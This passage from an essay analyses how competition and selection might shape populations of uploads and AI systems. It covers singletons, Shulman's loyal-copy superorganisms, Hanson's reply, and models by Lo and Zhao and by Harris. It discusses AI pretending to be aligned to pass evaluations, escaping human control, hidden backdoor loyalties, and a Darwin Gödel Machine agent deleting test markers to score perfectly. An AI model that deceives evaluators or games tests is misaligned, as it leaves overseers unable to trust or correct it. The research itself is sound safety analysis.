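That takes about 110 years if the gap is two percentage points a year, but only 110 weeks, or about two years, if the gap is two points a week.

| Coalition's starting share | Two points a year | Two points a month | Two points a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 years | 20 months | 20 weeks |
| 90% | 110 years | 9 years | 2 years |
| 99% | 230 years | 19 years | 4.4 years |

Raising the coalition's share from 90 to 99 percent roughly doubles the time it has, but whether the gap opens over years or weeks matters far more.

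The gap would probably widen as the whole economy sped up. Suppose both sides would grow equally fast if they reinvested everything, but the coalition spends a tenth of its potential investment on activities that don't produce growth. It will then grow a tenth more slowly than its rivals, who will catch up after their own economy has doubled about 32 times, however long each doubling takes. That would take about 720 years at the growth rate the IMF projects for 2026, 48 years at one doubling every 18 months, as in Hanson's model of machine intelligence, and a little over seven months at one doubling a week. A level of restraint that has almost no effect today could therefore be ruinous in a very fast economy.

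The coalition can use this time to turn its lead into a singleton, by persuading its rivals to join or forcing them to. States have negotiated many treaties in much less than 110 years. Two years would be tight, and seven months would probably be enough only if they had settled most of the terms beforehand. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that rapid AI progress would leave little time for long deliberation or trial and error, and that states may need to agree in advance on how to share power.

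These figures assume that the gap stays constant. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that rapid technological change can interrupt selection, because an institution that gives a country an advantage with one technology may be useless with the next. A faster economy would presumably change its technology faster too, and many advantages would then not last for 32 doublings. This helps a coalition less if it spends part of its income on things other than growth, because that spending would slow its growth with almost any technology.

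Bostrom argues that powers that expect to lose may abandon restraint before anyone overtakes them. If the coalition in the first example gave up when its share fell to two thirds, its policy would last 75 years instead of 110. If its members were sure they would eventually give up, they might see no point in starting. The effects of selection could then appear as soon as leaders changed their minds, before a single generation of copies had passed.

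A coalition that foresees losing its lead has the most bargaining power at the start, so it has a good reason to seek a binding agreement at once, but it also has a reason to attack. Bostrom shows that leaders may react early, but not which of these reactions they would choose.

### Forming a singleton after copying begins

Bostrom also considers what would happen if competition turned into a war for resources. When two species compete for the same niche, ecologists expect the less efficient one to die out, but uploads could form alliances, and eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents might fight on the same side. With technology to scan minds and control motives, agents might be able to prove they had joined an alliance permanently. Eudaemonic agents that negotiated good terms with the eventual winners would be safe, because their allies couldn't betray them later. The winning alliance would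 in effect be a singleton. Bostrom considers this route wasteful and dangerous, and would prefer to create a singleton without the war.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes other ways for a singleton to emerge from a world that already has several powers with digital minds. One is a second technological leap. For example, uploads working as researchers might invent an AI that can improve itself. If research that once took years now took hours, a lead of a few days could be enough for one power to dominate the others. The leader might also fear retaliation less, because destroying nine tenths of its population would achieve little if it could restore them from backups.

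Bostrom notes two limits on this argument. If spying and leaks speed up as much as research does, a short lead gives no advantage. The leap must also be fast relative to the rest of the world, so a breakthrough of a given speed gives a smaller lead when everything else is already advancing quickly.

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) considers several competing powers more likely than one, partly because of diminishing returns to intelligence, physical limits on how fast hardware can expand, and small gaps between competitors. If Millidge is right, a singleton would more likely come from an agreement than from one project's victory.

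Such an agreement could prevent arms races and limit population growth enough to guarantee a decent standard of living. To reach one, the parties would need to be able to detect cheating. Reliable lie detectors would help, but a leader could order subordinates to cheat secretly and then erase the memory of giving the order. Bostrom suggests that states submit key officials to regular tests for any intention to cheat, starting before anyone can make secret arrangements. They could also design an enforcement agency together and give it enough force to act against any of them. Loyal copies of a trusted mind might staff it.

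The parties would still have to divide the gains. If one agent could publicly bind itself to reject any deal giving it less than 99 percent, the others would have to choose between 1 percent and nothing. They could guard against this by first binding themselves to refuse unfair offers. Bostrom can't say what bargain would result, but he sees no clear reason why reaching one would take long if the parties were going to agree at all. If they didn't agree, one side might win a war, or the conflict might never end.

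Bostrom's optimism about speed depends on who is negotiating. Digital minds might reach an agreement in days that would take human diplomats years. But if humans still had to approve it while digital agents multiplied, selection would speed up without a faster institutional response.

### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers could support more people on the same land than hunter-gatherers, so they tended to win territorial conflicts, even though early farmers were less healthy and worse fed. After thousands of years of this competition, nearly everyone lived by farming.

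A world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future. Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to cover the first and some versions of the second. A strong defensive advantage is an alternative to a singleton, because a group that nobody can conquer needs no agreement with its rivals.

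No state has ever ruled the whole world, but uneven growth could make conquest possible. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent. A similar acceleration might raise a country's share from about 15 percent to, say, 95 percent. But the acceleration would have to happen in only one country, and several might accelerate at nearly the same time.

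As an example of coordination without a government, Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences, divided the fishing area into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved along one spot a day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. They could easily see a boat in the wrong place, but it would be hard to spot somebody running extra copies of a digital agent in a private data centre.

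Technology might help states trust one another. They could deposit money that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it. Assadi warns that joint construction is also risky, citing a 2015 programming contest about nuclear disarmament in which contestants wrote inspection software that looked legitimate but contained a hidden flaw. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead.

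Assadi's example of defence is the Andaman Islanders, whom the sea protected from farming societies until ships could reach them. Future groups might compete hard until they were secure and only then live as they wished. Strong defences already in place could work however fast selection acts, since nobody has to negotiate a response. But they protect only what a group already holds, so the group could still shrink to a tiny share of the world.

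If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these conditions, its probability is at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

Assadi doesn't supply numbers. If each of the three conditions had a 50 percent chance of arising when the previous ones had failed, the chance that none would arise would be 12.5 percent. To bring that below 1 percent, each would need a chance of about 79 percent, which is high for speculative developments.

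The formula leaves out timing, which Assadi discusses separately. Competition can change what the most powerful actors want. A world government formed after that can stop further selection and still choose a future that people before the competition would have rejected. On this view, a stabilizing arrangement has to be created before selection changes the values of those who would create it, which could happen well before incomes reach subsistence everywhere.

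Acting early also has dangers, and Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its leaders would have no outside example of a better way to live. Assadi suggests that it may be more promising to promote coordination among several powers than a world government.

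## Shulman's groups of loyal copies: copying as a means of coordination

Bostrom's singleton might have to form while digital agents were already multiplying, and it would have little chance of forming if only its competitors could work at software speed. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that governments could speed up too, because a state could copy loyal officials as easily as a business could copy workers.

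The officials would belong to a "superorganism", a group of related uploads who are each willing to be deleted for the group's shared aims. In an Oxford talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument to AI programs in general and compared such groups to social insects and the cells of a body.

### Why accepting deletion pays

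People work better at some hours than at others, and they need sleep. An upload could save its state regularly and find the saved state in which it was most productive. Whenever a short job came in, a copy started from that state would do the work and then end, freeing the machine for the next copy. If a job needed preparation, the upload could prepare once, save its state again and start copies from that state.

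Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy of uploads, puts the saving at a factor of two or three. Eliminating rest could account for all of that. An unbroken series of fresh copies would do twice as much work as an upload that works 12 of every 24 hours its machine runs, and three times as much as one that works eight. But an upload that regards deletion as death would rather escape than be deleted after an hour's work.

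Deletion also makes large experiments practical. A superorganism could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would do damage, but the group would need only a few successes.

These gains can accumulate, whereas the gain from fresh copies comes only once. Suppose the tested methods' effects on productivity follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 percent. The best of a thousand methods would raise productivity by about 3.2 percent, and the best of a million by about 4.9 percent. If later rounds went equally well, a group running a thousand trials per round would double its productivity in 22 rounds, and one running a million would do so in 15. The length of a round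 matters more than the number of copies, and a round must last at least as long as the training it tests.

Even a modest productivity advantage could be decisive once wages have reached subsistence. Suppose ordinary uploads earn 100 and pay 100 for their hardware, while members of a superorganism earn 110. The superorganism can offer 105 for each machine. Uploads living on wages can't match that, so they lose their machines as their leases end. A 10 percent productivity advantage could therefore let the superorganism replace almost all other uploads within one round of leases, far sooner than the takeover formula gives for a 10 percent growth advantage. Uploads that owned their machines could stay.

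Whoever pays for this training can recover the cost only by limiting the number of copies, as some of Hanson's upload families do. Patents might help, but Shulman expects uploads to be more tempting to pirate than any program today, because labour is such a large part of business costs. Members of a superorganism could limit their own numbers without help from the courts.

Shulman doesn't think suitable minds would be hard to find. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. The question didn't cover copies that live side by side, the relevant case here. But some people might regard deletion as death and accept it anyway, as soldiers accept death for their country. In a related point, a reviewer of Hanson's book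 at Econlib (2016) asked why employers who copy only a tiny, hand-picked group of humans wouldn't pick humble workaholics who serve without complaint.

### Copies as police

A government could put one saved mind through exhaustive psychological tests and staged temptations, and observe its software directly. Every copy would start with the loyalties of the original. To stop experience from changing those loyalties, after a short period of work the government would replace each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state. Shulman imagines billions of such copies staffing an army, a civil service and a police force, perhaps with one officer for every other resident. These copies could enforce limits on copying, ban weapons of mass destruction or uphold a liberal constitution.

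Copying officers would shorten two parts of a government's response time, noticing and enforcing. At one doubling an hour, one officer could become a million in 20 hours. But the government would need machines to run the copies, and if competing uploads already filled every machine, it would first have to take some back. It could avoid that delay by reserving hardware in advance. Deciding what the officers should enforce could take as long as before.

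The cost of inspection depends on how closely the inspectors watch. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an upload is roughly proportional to its speed. If each resident had one inspector, the inspectors would use half of the machines if everyone ran at the same speed, but only about 1 percent if the inspectors ran a hundred times slower. Slower inspectors would also take longer to spot an illegal copy.

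### Copies as treaty inspectors

Two countries that distrust each other could form joint inspection teams, each contributing copies of a mind it trusts. The teams would run inside open-source software that protected them from tampering. All members would check the same sensor data, and each could independently alert the outside world to a violation. Their messages would be public, and too short to hide codes. The inspectors would regularly be reset to their saved state, erasing their memory of what they had seen, so a country could admit them to secret sites without fear that they would bring back information useful for an attack.

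Hanson's book describes a smaller device of this kind, called a "safe". Two copies go into a sealed computer, one shows the other its secret evidence, and the only output is a single yes or no. The technical report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers an AI version, in which a system that both sides trust evaluates AI models and reveals only the results. According to the report, such a system would be very useful but depends on favourable developments in AI technology.

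If enough states joined such a scheme, they would form a singleton. Inspection by copies removes one obstacle, the fear that other parties will cheat, but the parties would still have to divide the gains.

### An easier singleton, for better or worse

Shulman concludes that uploads would make a singleton easier to form than we might otherwise expect. That lowers the risk of endless competition but raises the risk that a singleton with bad values will rule permanently. A dictator could use the same police as a democracy, and the officers would never grow old or change their minds.

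Uniform loyalty also removes a safeguard. If each of a thousand separately recruited guards has an independent 1 percent chance of joining a coup, there is almost no chance that most of them will. If all thousand are copies of one mind in the same state, there may be a 1 percent chance that they all join. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman said that democracies partly depend on soldiers who would refuse to take part in a coup, and that automated forces would need an equivalent. He proposed that rival political factions jointly audit the machines' motives and approve them by a large majority.

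States might have little time to set up these safeguards. If economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed superorganisms could soon overpower one that banned them. The country with superorganisms might also fear retaliation less, like Bostrom's leader with backups. In Shulman's example, retaliation kills 90 percent of the attacker's population, which a superorganism could treat as routine deletion. The population would recover after 3.3 doublings, or about ten weeks if hardware doubles every three weeks and two and a half years if hardware doubles every nine months.

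Selection would meanwhile continue. Because a small loss of productivity could push a group below subsistence, groups would be under pressure to adopt software changes that might cause insanity or alter their values. A singleton might form only after selection had changed its founders' values, a risk Assadi also warns about. Shulman therefore suggests carefully choosing, testing and cultivating the earliest uploads, so that the superorganisms that grow from them keep more of our values.

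### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He separated the general claim that evolution tends towards superorganisms from the claim that uploads are especially suited to forming them.

Hanson responds to the general claim by observing that winning systems often enforce shared values on a small scale but do so much less on a large one. The parts of one brain share values more than the members of a species do, and a firm's staff share them more than a nation's citizens do. Shulman seems to treat values as a small file that takes almost no resources to store in every part of a large system. Hanson doubts that values separate so neatly from the rest of a mind. Parts that adapt to different circumstances may develop different values, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources. Even perfectly shared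 values don't guarantee good coordination. If sharing values became more worthwhile, Hanson would expect groups somewhat larger than today's, but far smaller than one that covers the world.

Hanson argues that a single upload template adapts poorly to varied work. Copies assigned to different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them again. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the specialist in that task. Evolution has also long shaped human minds to fit into loyal teams, so making them even more loyal might reduce their mental agility.

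Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade can provide most of the economic gains more cheaply. An upload could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. This would favour uploads that peacefully accept such deals, which requires much less than devotion to a superorganism. Property rights would be needed anyway to protect uploads from theft and enslavement by other families of copies, and applying them within a family would cost little more.

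In another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson argues that farming societies relied on strong family clans, but industrial societies suppressed them because clans discouraged people from moving to new jobs and from dealing fairly with outsiders. He argues that firms run by uploads would have similar reasons to avoid depending on one family of copies.

### Which premises matter most

Hanson's reply is strongest against a single superorganism that runs the whole economy. It is much weaker against a police force of copies, which only has to do a narrow job well enough. Hanson accepts much of this in his own book. In the world he describes, short-lived copies do most of the work, police copies examine private information and report only violations, and strong central rulers become more feasible. Most wages go to the thousand most productive families, but each receives on average no more than a tenth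 of a percent of the total, so Hanson expects shifting coalitions of families in politics.

How far superorganisms spread through the economy depends on how much workers learn on the job. If a fresh copy does twice as much work as a worker that rests, and the resting worker improves by 1 percent a day, the resting worker catches up after 70 days. Fresh copies therefore suit jobs in which experience stops helping after a few weeks. For other jobs, a superorganism could save a new template after each period of learning, but its loyalties might have changed, so somebody would have to test them again.

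It is also unclear whether the history of firms is a good guide. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that successful companies haven't taken over every market partly because they can't copy themselves. A firm made of AI copies could copy itself, and its staff would have no private aims that conflicted with the firm's. A central AI might also absorb what its copies learned, which would answer Hanson's point about merging, at least for AI systems. Patel expects much larger firms as a result, but doesn't think it inevitable that one would absorb the economy, because a firm's internal plans need correction from profits and losses outside it. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) also calls the idea that AI's future is a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong".

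Contracts could replace loyalty in ordinary work only if somebody enforced them. An upload that agreed to be switched off when its money ran out might later change its mind. The police who switched it off would have to be trustworthy, so Hanson's economy might still need a small group of tested copies.

Everything Shulman proposes for governments depends on those tests. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a related proposal to have AI enforce a constitution and to reload stored copies of the original system to check its successors. This check can reveal changes since the first version, but if that version was secretly disloyal, every copy of it will be too.

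In the 2024 interview, Shulman said it was very difficult at the time to be sure that an AI system from another company or country had the loyalties its makers claimed. Someone could train it to behave normally until it received a secret code word and then change sides. Publishing the source code would help but wouldn't be enough, since people have slipped deliberate flaws into open-source software. Shulman urged governments to fund research on detecting hidden loyalties before their armies came to depend on systems that contractors had built.

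## Mathematical models of how many generations selection needs

Hanson, Bostrom and Shulman describe which digital agents selection would favour, but say little about how many generations it would need. Two papers from November 2026 by Lo and Zhao, finance researchers at MIT, quantify this. In the first, they model AI systems that compete for computing power while relying on humans to repair them. In the companion paper, they compare selection with two other ways a population of agents can change: learning and deliberate search.

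### Helping humans as insurance

In the first model, a lineage is a group of AI systems that share a heritable way of behaving, such as a family of models built from one training recipe. Lo and Zhao measure a lineage's size in units of computing power, each just large enough to run one copy of a reference model. One generation is a cycle of training and deployment, which they estimate takes roughly three months to a year, so one human generation spans between 25 and 120 AI generations.

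In each cycle, a unit is either self-directed or aligned. A self-directed unit spends everything it earns on making more copies. An aligned unit gives up a fraction c of its earnings to provide a service to people, such as public health work. "Aligned" here describes only a unit's behavior, not its goals. A lineage passes on the trait x, the share of its units that are aligned.

Aligned behaviour would die out unless something offset the disadvantage of helping people. A healthier human population may be able to support more AI, but that benefits every lineage, including those that did nothing to help. In Lo and Zhao's mathematical model, the offset comes from how humans respond to shared failures. Copies of one AI model can all fail together because they share weights and infrastructure. This happens in each cycle with probability p, and humans then choose which units to restore. If they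 favour the aligned ones, the better chance of being restored can offset the disadvantage of helping people.

The simplest case is one in which humans restore only aligned units and no AI system can restore itself. Suppose a restored unit leaves H successors after a failure, and a self-directed unit leaves m successors in a normal cycle. The lineage's long-run growth rate is then

g(x) = p ln(Hx) + (1 − p) ln(m(1 − cx))

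A larger share of aligned units, x, helps a lineage after a failure but slows its growth the rest of the time. The growth rate is highest at x = p/c, where p is the fraction of cycles with a failure and c is the fraction of earnings that aligned behaviour costs. If failures strike in 5 percent of cycles and aligned behaviour costs 10 percent of earnings, selection favours a lineage in which half the units are aligned. An entirely self-directed lineage (x = 0) grows fastest until the first failure, which destroys it.

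Real help would be less precise, and AI systems might learn to repair themselves. Let s be the probability that humans restore an aligned unit and 1 − s the probability that they restore a self-directed one. Let h be the systems' own repair capacity as a fraction of the human capacity. The favoured share becomes

x = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

or zero if that is negative. In the same example, aligned behaviour disappears if s is below about 74 percent, even when AI systems can't repair themselves at all. It also disappears under perfect targeting once h reaches about 53 percent.

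Both conditions could weaken. As the number of AI systems grows, a fixed amount of human repair work must be divided among more of them. Checking which systems deserve help also takes effort from the people who do it, while everyone else shares the benefit.

The formula also assumes that units within a lineage behave independently, which is doubtful for copies of one program. If they all act alike in each cycle, the lineage can no longer spread its risk, and selection favours either complete alignment or none. Under that condition, aligned behaviour in the example with perfect targeting disappears once h passes about 16 percent.

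### How quickly the better lineage takes over

The minimum takeover time that Lo and Zhao proved depends on the starting ratio z and on g₁ and g₂, the growth rates of the better type and its rival:

expected takeover time ≥ ln(1/z) / (g₁ − g₂)

The result is a minimum because a single failure can move the better type well past its rival, and the average wait includes that overshoot.

A lineage with half its units aligned can also outgrow one with a quarter aligned, under the same 5 and 10 percent figures. The half-aligned lineage shrinks by about 2.6 percent relative to the other in each normal cycle and doubles in relative size in each failure, for a net gain of about 1 percent a generation. If it starts at a millionth of the other's size, it needs at least 1,380 generations on average to catch up.

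The advantage shrinks to about an eighth of a percent against a lineage that is 40 percent aligned, and the same takeover needs at least 11,400 generations. Selection can therefore remove badly adapted lineages fairly quickly but still take a very long time to replace one good lineage with a slightly better one.

Luck also matters more than the smooth formula suggests. If the half-aligned and quarter-aligned lineages start at equal size, the better one will be behind after 250 generations about one time in five, because too few failures have occurred. Someone who watched a single population for that long could easily misjudge which type selection favors.

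### Penalties, and what follows when they end

Humans currently decide which AI systems to deploy and fund, so they can influence selection before failures occur. Lo and Zhao model this influence as a penalty that removes some of the successors of any system that an evaluator judges to be self-directed. A light penalty doesn't make up for the disadvantage of behaving well. A heavy one does more damage when evaluators mistakenly apply it to aligned systems.

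In their example, aligned behaviour reduces a system's successors by 10 percent, and evaluators misjudge one system in ten. A self-directed system can pretend to be aligned, which reduces its successors by 15 percent, or escape human control, which reduces them by 20 percent. Aligned systems do best only if the penalty for failing evaluation removes between about 12 and 56 percent of a system's successors. At 90 percent, pretenders do better because they always pass. By the takeover formula, pretenders that began as one in a million would then overtake aligned systems after about 370 generations. A regulator who responded to bad behaviour with the most severe penalty possible could cause this without noticing, since pretenders look aligned.

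Lo and Zhao then suppose that the restrictions end because AI systems can replicate without human permission. In the worst case, humans help aligned and self-directed systems alike, so alignment reduces a system's replication without bringing it any extra help. If that reduction is 5 percent per AI generation, failures are rare and a human generation spans 50 AI generations, the ratio of aligned to self-directed systems falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, of its starting value within one human generation. If the two types began in equal numbers, there would then be about 13 self-directed systems for every aligned one.

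The decline is slower if humans still favour aligned systems when they repair failures. Lo and Zhao simulated three such cases. In each, 40 generations of penalties and rewards made nearly the whole population aligned, and then the penalties and rewards stopped. Over the next 50 generations, the aligned share averaged at least 0.87 in all three cases. The long-run shares under selection were much lower, at 0.48, 0.38 and 0.20. The median time to come within 0.05 of those values ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations.

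Slow change gives institutions more time to respond, but it also makes the need to respond harder to see. In these simulations, Lo and Zhao assume that the human population will eventually decline as AI becomes more abundant unless at least a third of AI activity is aligned. The population heading for 0.20 would eventually fall below that threshold, but for decades anyone who measured it would find that most systems were still helping.

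### Why support has to start early

The order of events matters as well as their speed. Suppose humans eventually direct repairs and rewards to aligned systems accurately enough for selection to favour them. If they begin before restrictions end, the aligned types start from the large share that the restrictions produced, and the population moves from there towards its long-run mix. If they begin afterwards, the aligned types' share will have been shrinking in the meantime and must first recover.

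The aligned type can take much longer to recover its share than to lose it. In the example with a 5 percent disadvantage, 50 generations of indiscriminate help reduce the ratio to 0.077. If a new policy then gives the aligned type a 1 percent advantage, the ratio takes about 260 generations to return to its starting value, about five times as long as the decline took. After 250 generations of indiscriminate help, the ratio would be less than three in a million, and a small population might contain no aligned systems.

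Unlike an extinct animal, an aligned type that had died out could be restored if somebody had kept the file. But it would start out rare, and its supporters would have to give it a long time or a lot of computing power to spread.

This makes targeted support similar to a cap that a cloud provider sets in advance. Deciding on it early has few drawbacks, and the harm from delay grows with every generation.

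### Converting generations into calendar time

The table shows how long these processes take at different generation times. The last two columns are the ends of the range that Lo and Zhao consider realistic today.

| Process | Generations | One an hour | One a day | One every three months | One a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned type falls to 0.077 of its relative size | 50 | 2 days | 50 days | 12.5 years | 50 years |
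| Pretending type overtakes aligned type | 370 | 15 days | 1 year | 93 years | 370 years |
| Fastest simulated mix settles | 600 | 25 days | 1.6 years | 150 years | 600 years |
| Slowest simulated mix settles | 2,200 | 92 days | 6 years | 550 years | 2,200 years |

If each generation takes as long as one of today's training cycles, even the fastest of these processes leaves time to pass legislation, and most leave time to negotiate a treaty. At one generation an hour, none leaves time for either unless the parties have already agreed on most of the terms.

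The hourly column depends on the large assumption that the share of successors a system gives up for alignment and its chance of failure stay the same per generation. Lo and Zhao note that both are quantities per cycle, so their results depend on what counts as a generation. Suppose a system gives up 5 percent of its successors every six months. Dividing those six months into 4,380 hourly steps doesn't change the outcome, because the system gives up about 0.0012 percent an hour and its relative size after 25 years is still 0.077. Selection speeds up only if as much replacement happens in an hour as previously happened in six months.

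The figures in the first two rows require only that the whole running population turn over every hour. Those in the last two rows also depend on failures. A 5 percent chance of failure in each hourly generation would mean that all the copies of a model broke down together more than once a day on average. That seems unlikely to last, since the operators would presumably fix the cause. The range of 25 to 92 days is therefore better read as a hypothetical than as an estimate of the effect of faster AI.

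More generally, Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not quantitative forecasts, because the important parameters are so hard to estimate. Nobody can calculate p from past shared failures of the kind the model describes, because there is no record of them.

To see how much this matters, they drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters from ranges they considered illustrative. Selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in 2.4 percent of the draws. When they made four of the ranges more favourable, the figure rose to 99.7 percent. They warn against reading either number as a probability.

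Even with exact parameters, the outcome would be uncertain. In another set of simulations, human numbers and AI behaviour influence each other, and a larger human population has more capacity for repair. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 sequences of failures from the same starting point. In 52 percent of them, alignment rose high enough to secure human growth within ten human generations. In one of the others, the human population declined towards zero after a first generation with only one failure, because the AI population had grown before human repair capacity could catch up.

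Those simulations also assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever selection currently favours, which is hard to reconcile with settling times of up to 45 human generations. Lo and Zhao acknowledge this. The simulations also leave out AI developers, and AI systems that foresee selection and deliberately change their behaviour or influence their evaluators.

### Faster change through learning and search

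So far each lineage has kept the behaviour it started with. In the companion paper, Lo and Zhao relax this assumption and compare three mechanisms in the same setting. Agents choose between two actions, and in each generation only the agents that chose the successful one leave successors. If the first action succeeds 60 percent of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 60 percent of its agents choose that action. If all its agents chose it, the lineage would die out the first time the action failed.

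In the simulations, the first action's chance of success suddenly rises from 40 to 60 percent. One agent in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already chooses this action 60 percent of the time, while the rest still choose it 40 percent of the time. Lo and Zhao count the generations until the growth the population loses to poor adaptation has fallen by 99 percent.

Under the first mechanism, Darwinian evolution, no individual changes its behaviour, so the population improves only as the rare lineage spreads. That takes about 145 generations on average, with almost no visible improvement for most of them. Each further tenfold reduction in the lineage's starting share adds about 28 generations.

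The second mechanism is named after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the French naturalist associated with the idea that offspring inherit traits their parents acquire. In each generation, the poorly adapted agents learn enough to close 10 percent of the remaining gap, and their successors start from there. This takes about 22 generations and works even if no agent had the right behaviour at first.

In the third, which Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, agents also produce altered versions of themselves. An outside evaluator picks the best version, which then learns as before. Each version closes a random part of the gap, up to half. The population adapts in 6.2 generations with one version per generation and in 3.9 with ten. Further versions add little, because none can close more than half the gap.

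Learning doesn't always beat selection. Let λ be the fraction of the gap that learning closes in each generation, and Δ the better lineage's advantage in logarithmic growth. Lo and Zhao prove that in the long run the second mechanism is faster than the first if

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

In the example Δ is 0.081, so learning must close at least 7.8 percent of the gap per generation. With λ at 1 percent, adaptation takes 223 generations, longer than with selection alone. Slow learning can delay adaptation because it makes the worse lineage more competitive, so the better lineage spreads more slowly.

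Search, by contrast, always speeds up learning in this model, but only because Lo and Zhao assume that every altered version is an improvement. Many real redesigns make a program worse. Testing also takes time. If agents have to test versions one after another, each generation gets longer, and beyond some number, extra versions slow adaptation.

At one generation an hour, the three mechanisms take about six days, 22 hours and six hours. Hourly generations are easier to imagine in this model than in the first, because a generation is one cycle of improvement, which need not include training a new model from scratch.

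Long leases slow selection by limiting turnover among agents, but they would do little to slow change through learning. An operator who finds a better method can install it in agents that already have machines.

### Reaching the wrong target sooner

These results assume that the evaluator knows which behaviour is best. Lo and Zhao also find that when it doesn't, the agents approach its mistaken target at the same rate as they would have approached the right one. Additional search gets them to the mistaken target faster, and the evaluator's own measure doesn't reveal the error.

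Suppose the evaluator rewards an even split when 60 to 40 works best. With one altered version per generation, the agents come close to the even split in about six generations. Their true performance improves at first, since an even split is better than 40 to 60, but it stops improving after they recover about three quarters of the lost growth.

Selection can still correct the mistake, because it acts on results in the real environment and not on the evaluator's scores. But the lineage with the right behaviour now has an advantage of only about 2 percent. If it began as one agent in 10,000, it needs around 460 generations to reach equal numbers. A smaller error does less harm but lasts far longer. With a target of 59 percent instead of 50, correction would take more than 44,000 generations, or five years at one generation an hour.

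Lo and Zhao mention a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code. One agent earned a perfect score on a test for hallucinated tool use (falsely claiming to have used a tool) by removing the markers the test used to detect such claims.

This mainly affects how long an institution takes to notice a change. If regulators rely on the same test scores as the agents, they will see more good results from faster search but get no warning. Lo and Zhao recommend independent evaluation before anyone keeps or deploys an improvement. They would also consider limiting the scale of automated search or suspending self-improvement for a time if AI systems change faster than people can assess them.

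The times could be shorter than four to six generations, because the model holds the effectiveness of learning, the number of versions and the quality of the evaluator constant. Lo and Zhao point out that a system that improved its own ability to improve could speed up further, but they leave the effects of that feedback to future research.

### When successors are less fit than their parents

Lo and Zhao assume in both papers that successors are never worse than their parents at whatever the evaluator or the environment rewards. Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, drops that assumption in the April 2026 model of self-designing AI, in which a program's fitness is the computing power that humans give its successors.

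The Price equation shows what can go wrong. If the trait of interest is fitness itself, the equation becomes

change in average fitness = Var(f)/f̄ + average of (f′ − f)

Here f′ is the expected fitness of a program's successors. The first term can't be negative. If successors exactly match their parents, the second term is zero, so average fitness can't fall. This is a version of a theorem the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930.

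If half the programs in a population have a fitness of 1 and half have a fitness of 3, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so selection raises the average to 2.5. But if every program designs successors that are 20 percent less fit than itself, the average falls back to 2, which cancels the gain from selection.

In Harris's simplest example, one program designs a second, which designs a third, and each is worse than the last. Fitness can fall towards zero because there are never two types for selection to act on. Harris acknowledges that a capable designer would have little reason to do this, but a temporary loss of fitness might be a necessary step towards a much better design. Long-run success in the model depends on how well a program's whole line of descendants does, so a program that performs best today can still lose to one that designs better successors.

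Harris also finds conditions under which average fitness converges on the highest value that any line of descent can reach. This happens if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever produces further copies of itself. The best designs then survive even if their redesigned relatives get worse. It isn't enough for every program to have some chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, because average fitness can then go up and down forever.

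This condition should be fairly easy to meet in software, since an operator can keep running an unmodified copy of a program. But Harris's theorem gives only the eventual result, not the number of generations needed, so reaching the best reachable design could take anywhere from three redesigns to three thousand.

High fitness is good for people only if they reward the right things. Harris considers a case in which human judges reward a program for both its capability and its skill at deceiving them, and its fitness is the sum of the two. If the conditions for rising fitness hold, the population ends up with as much of both as it can reach. In Lo and Zhao's example of heavy penalties, pretending to be aligned has a disadvantage, so selection favors it only under certain conditions. Deception has no disadvantage in Harris's example, so nothing counteracts selection for it.

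Harris suggests allocating computing power according to objective tests instead of human impressions. Programs might still cheat on the tests, but selection would no longer specifically reward the ability to fool people.

Harris calls these conclusions provisional and the model extremely simplified. Programs in it can't communicate, form coalitions or combine their code. They also can't adjust to what humans do, and humans can't adjust to them, so the model can't be used to work out whether a government that saw a dangerous trait spreading would have time to change the rules.

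## Experiments with populations of language-model agents

Lo and Zhao had to assume the growth advantages and failure rates in their models. Researchers can now measure how quickly behaviour changes in small populations of language-model agents, AI programs built on a model that reads and writes text. In one experiment from 2026, a simulated market removed unprofitable agents and copied profitable ones. In another, cheating spread among the agents even though nobody copied any of them.

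### Selection in a simulated market

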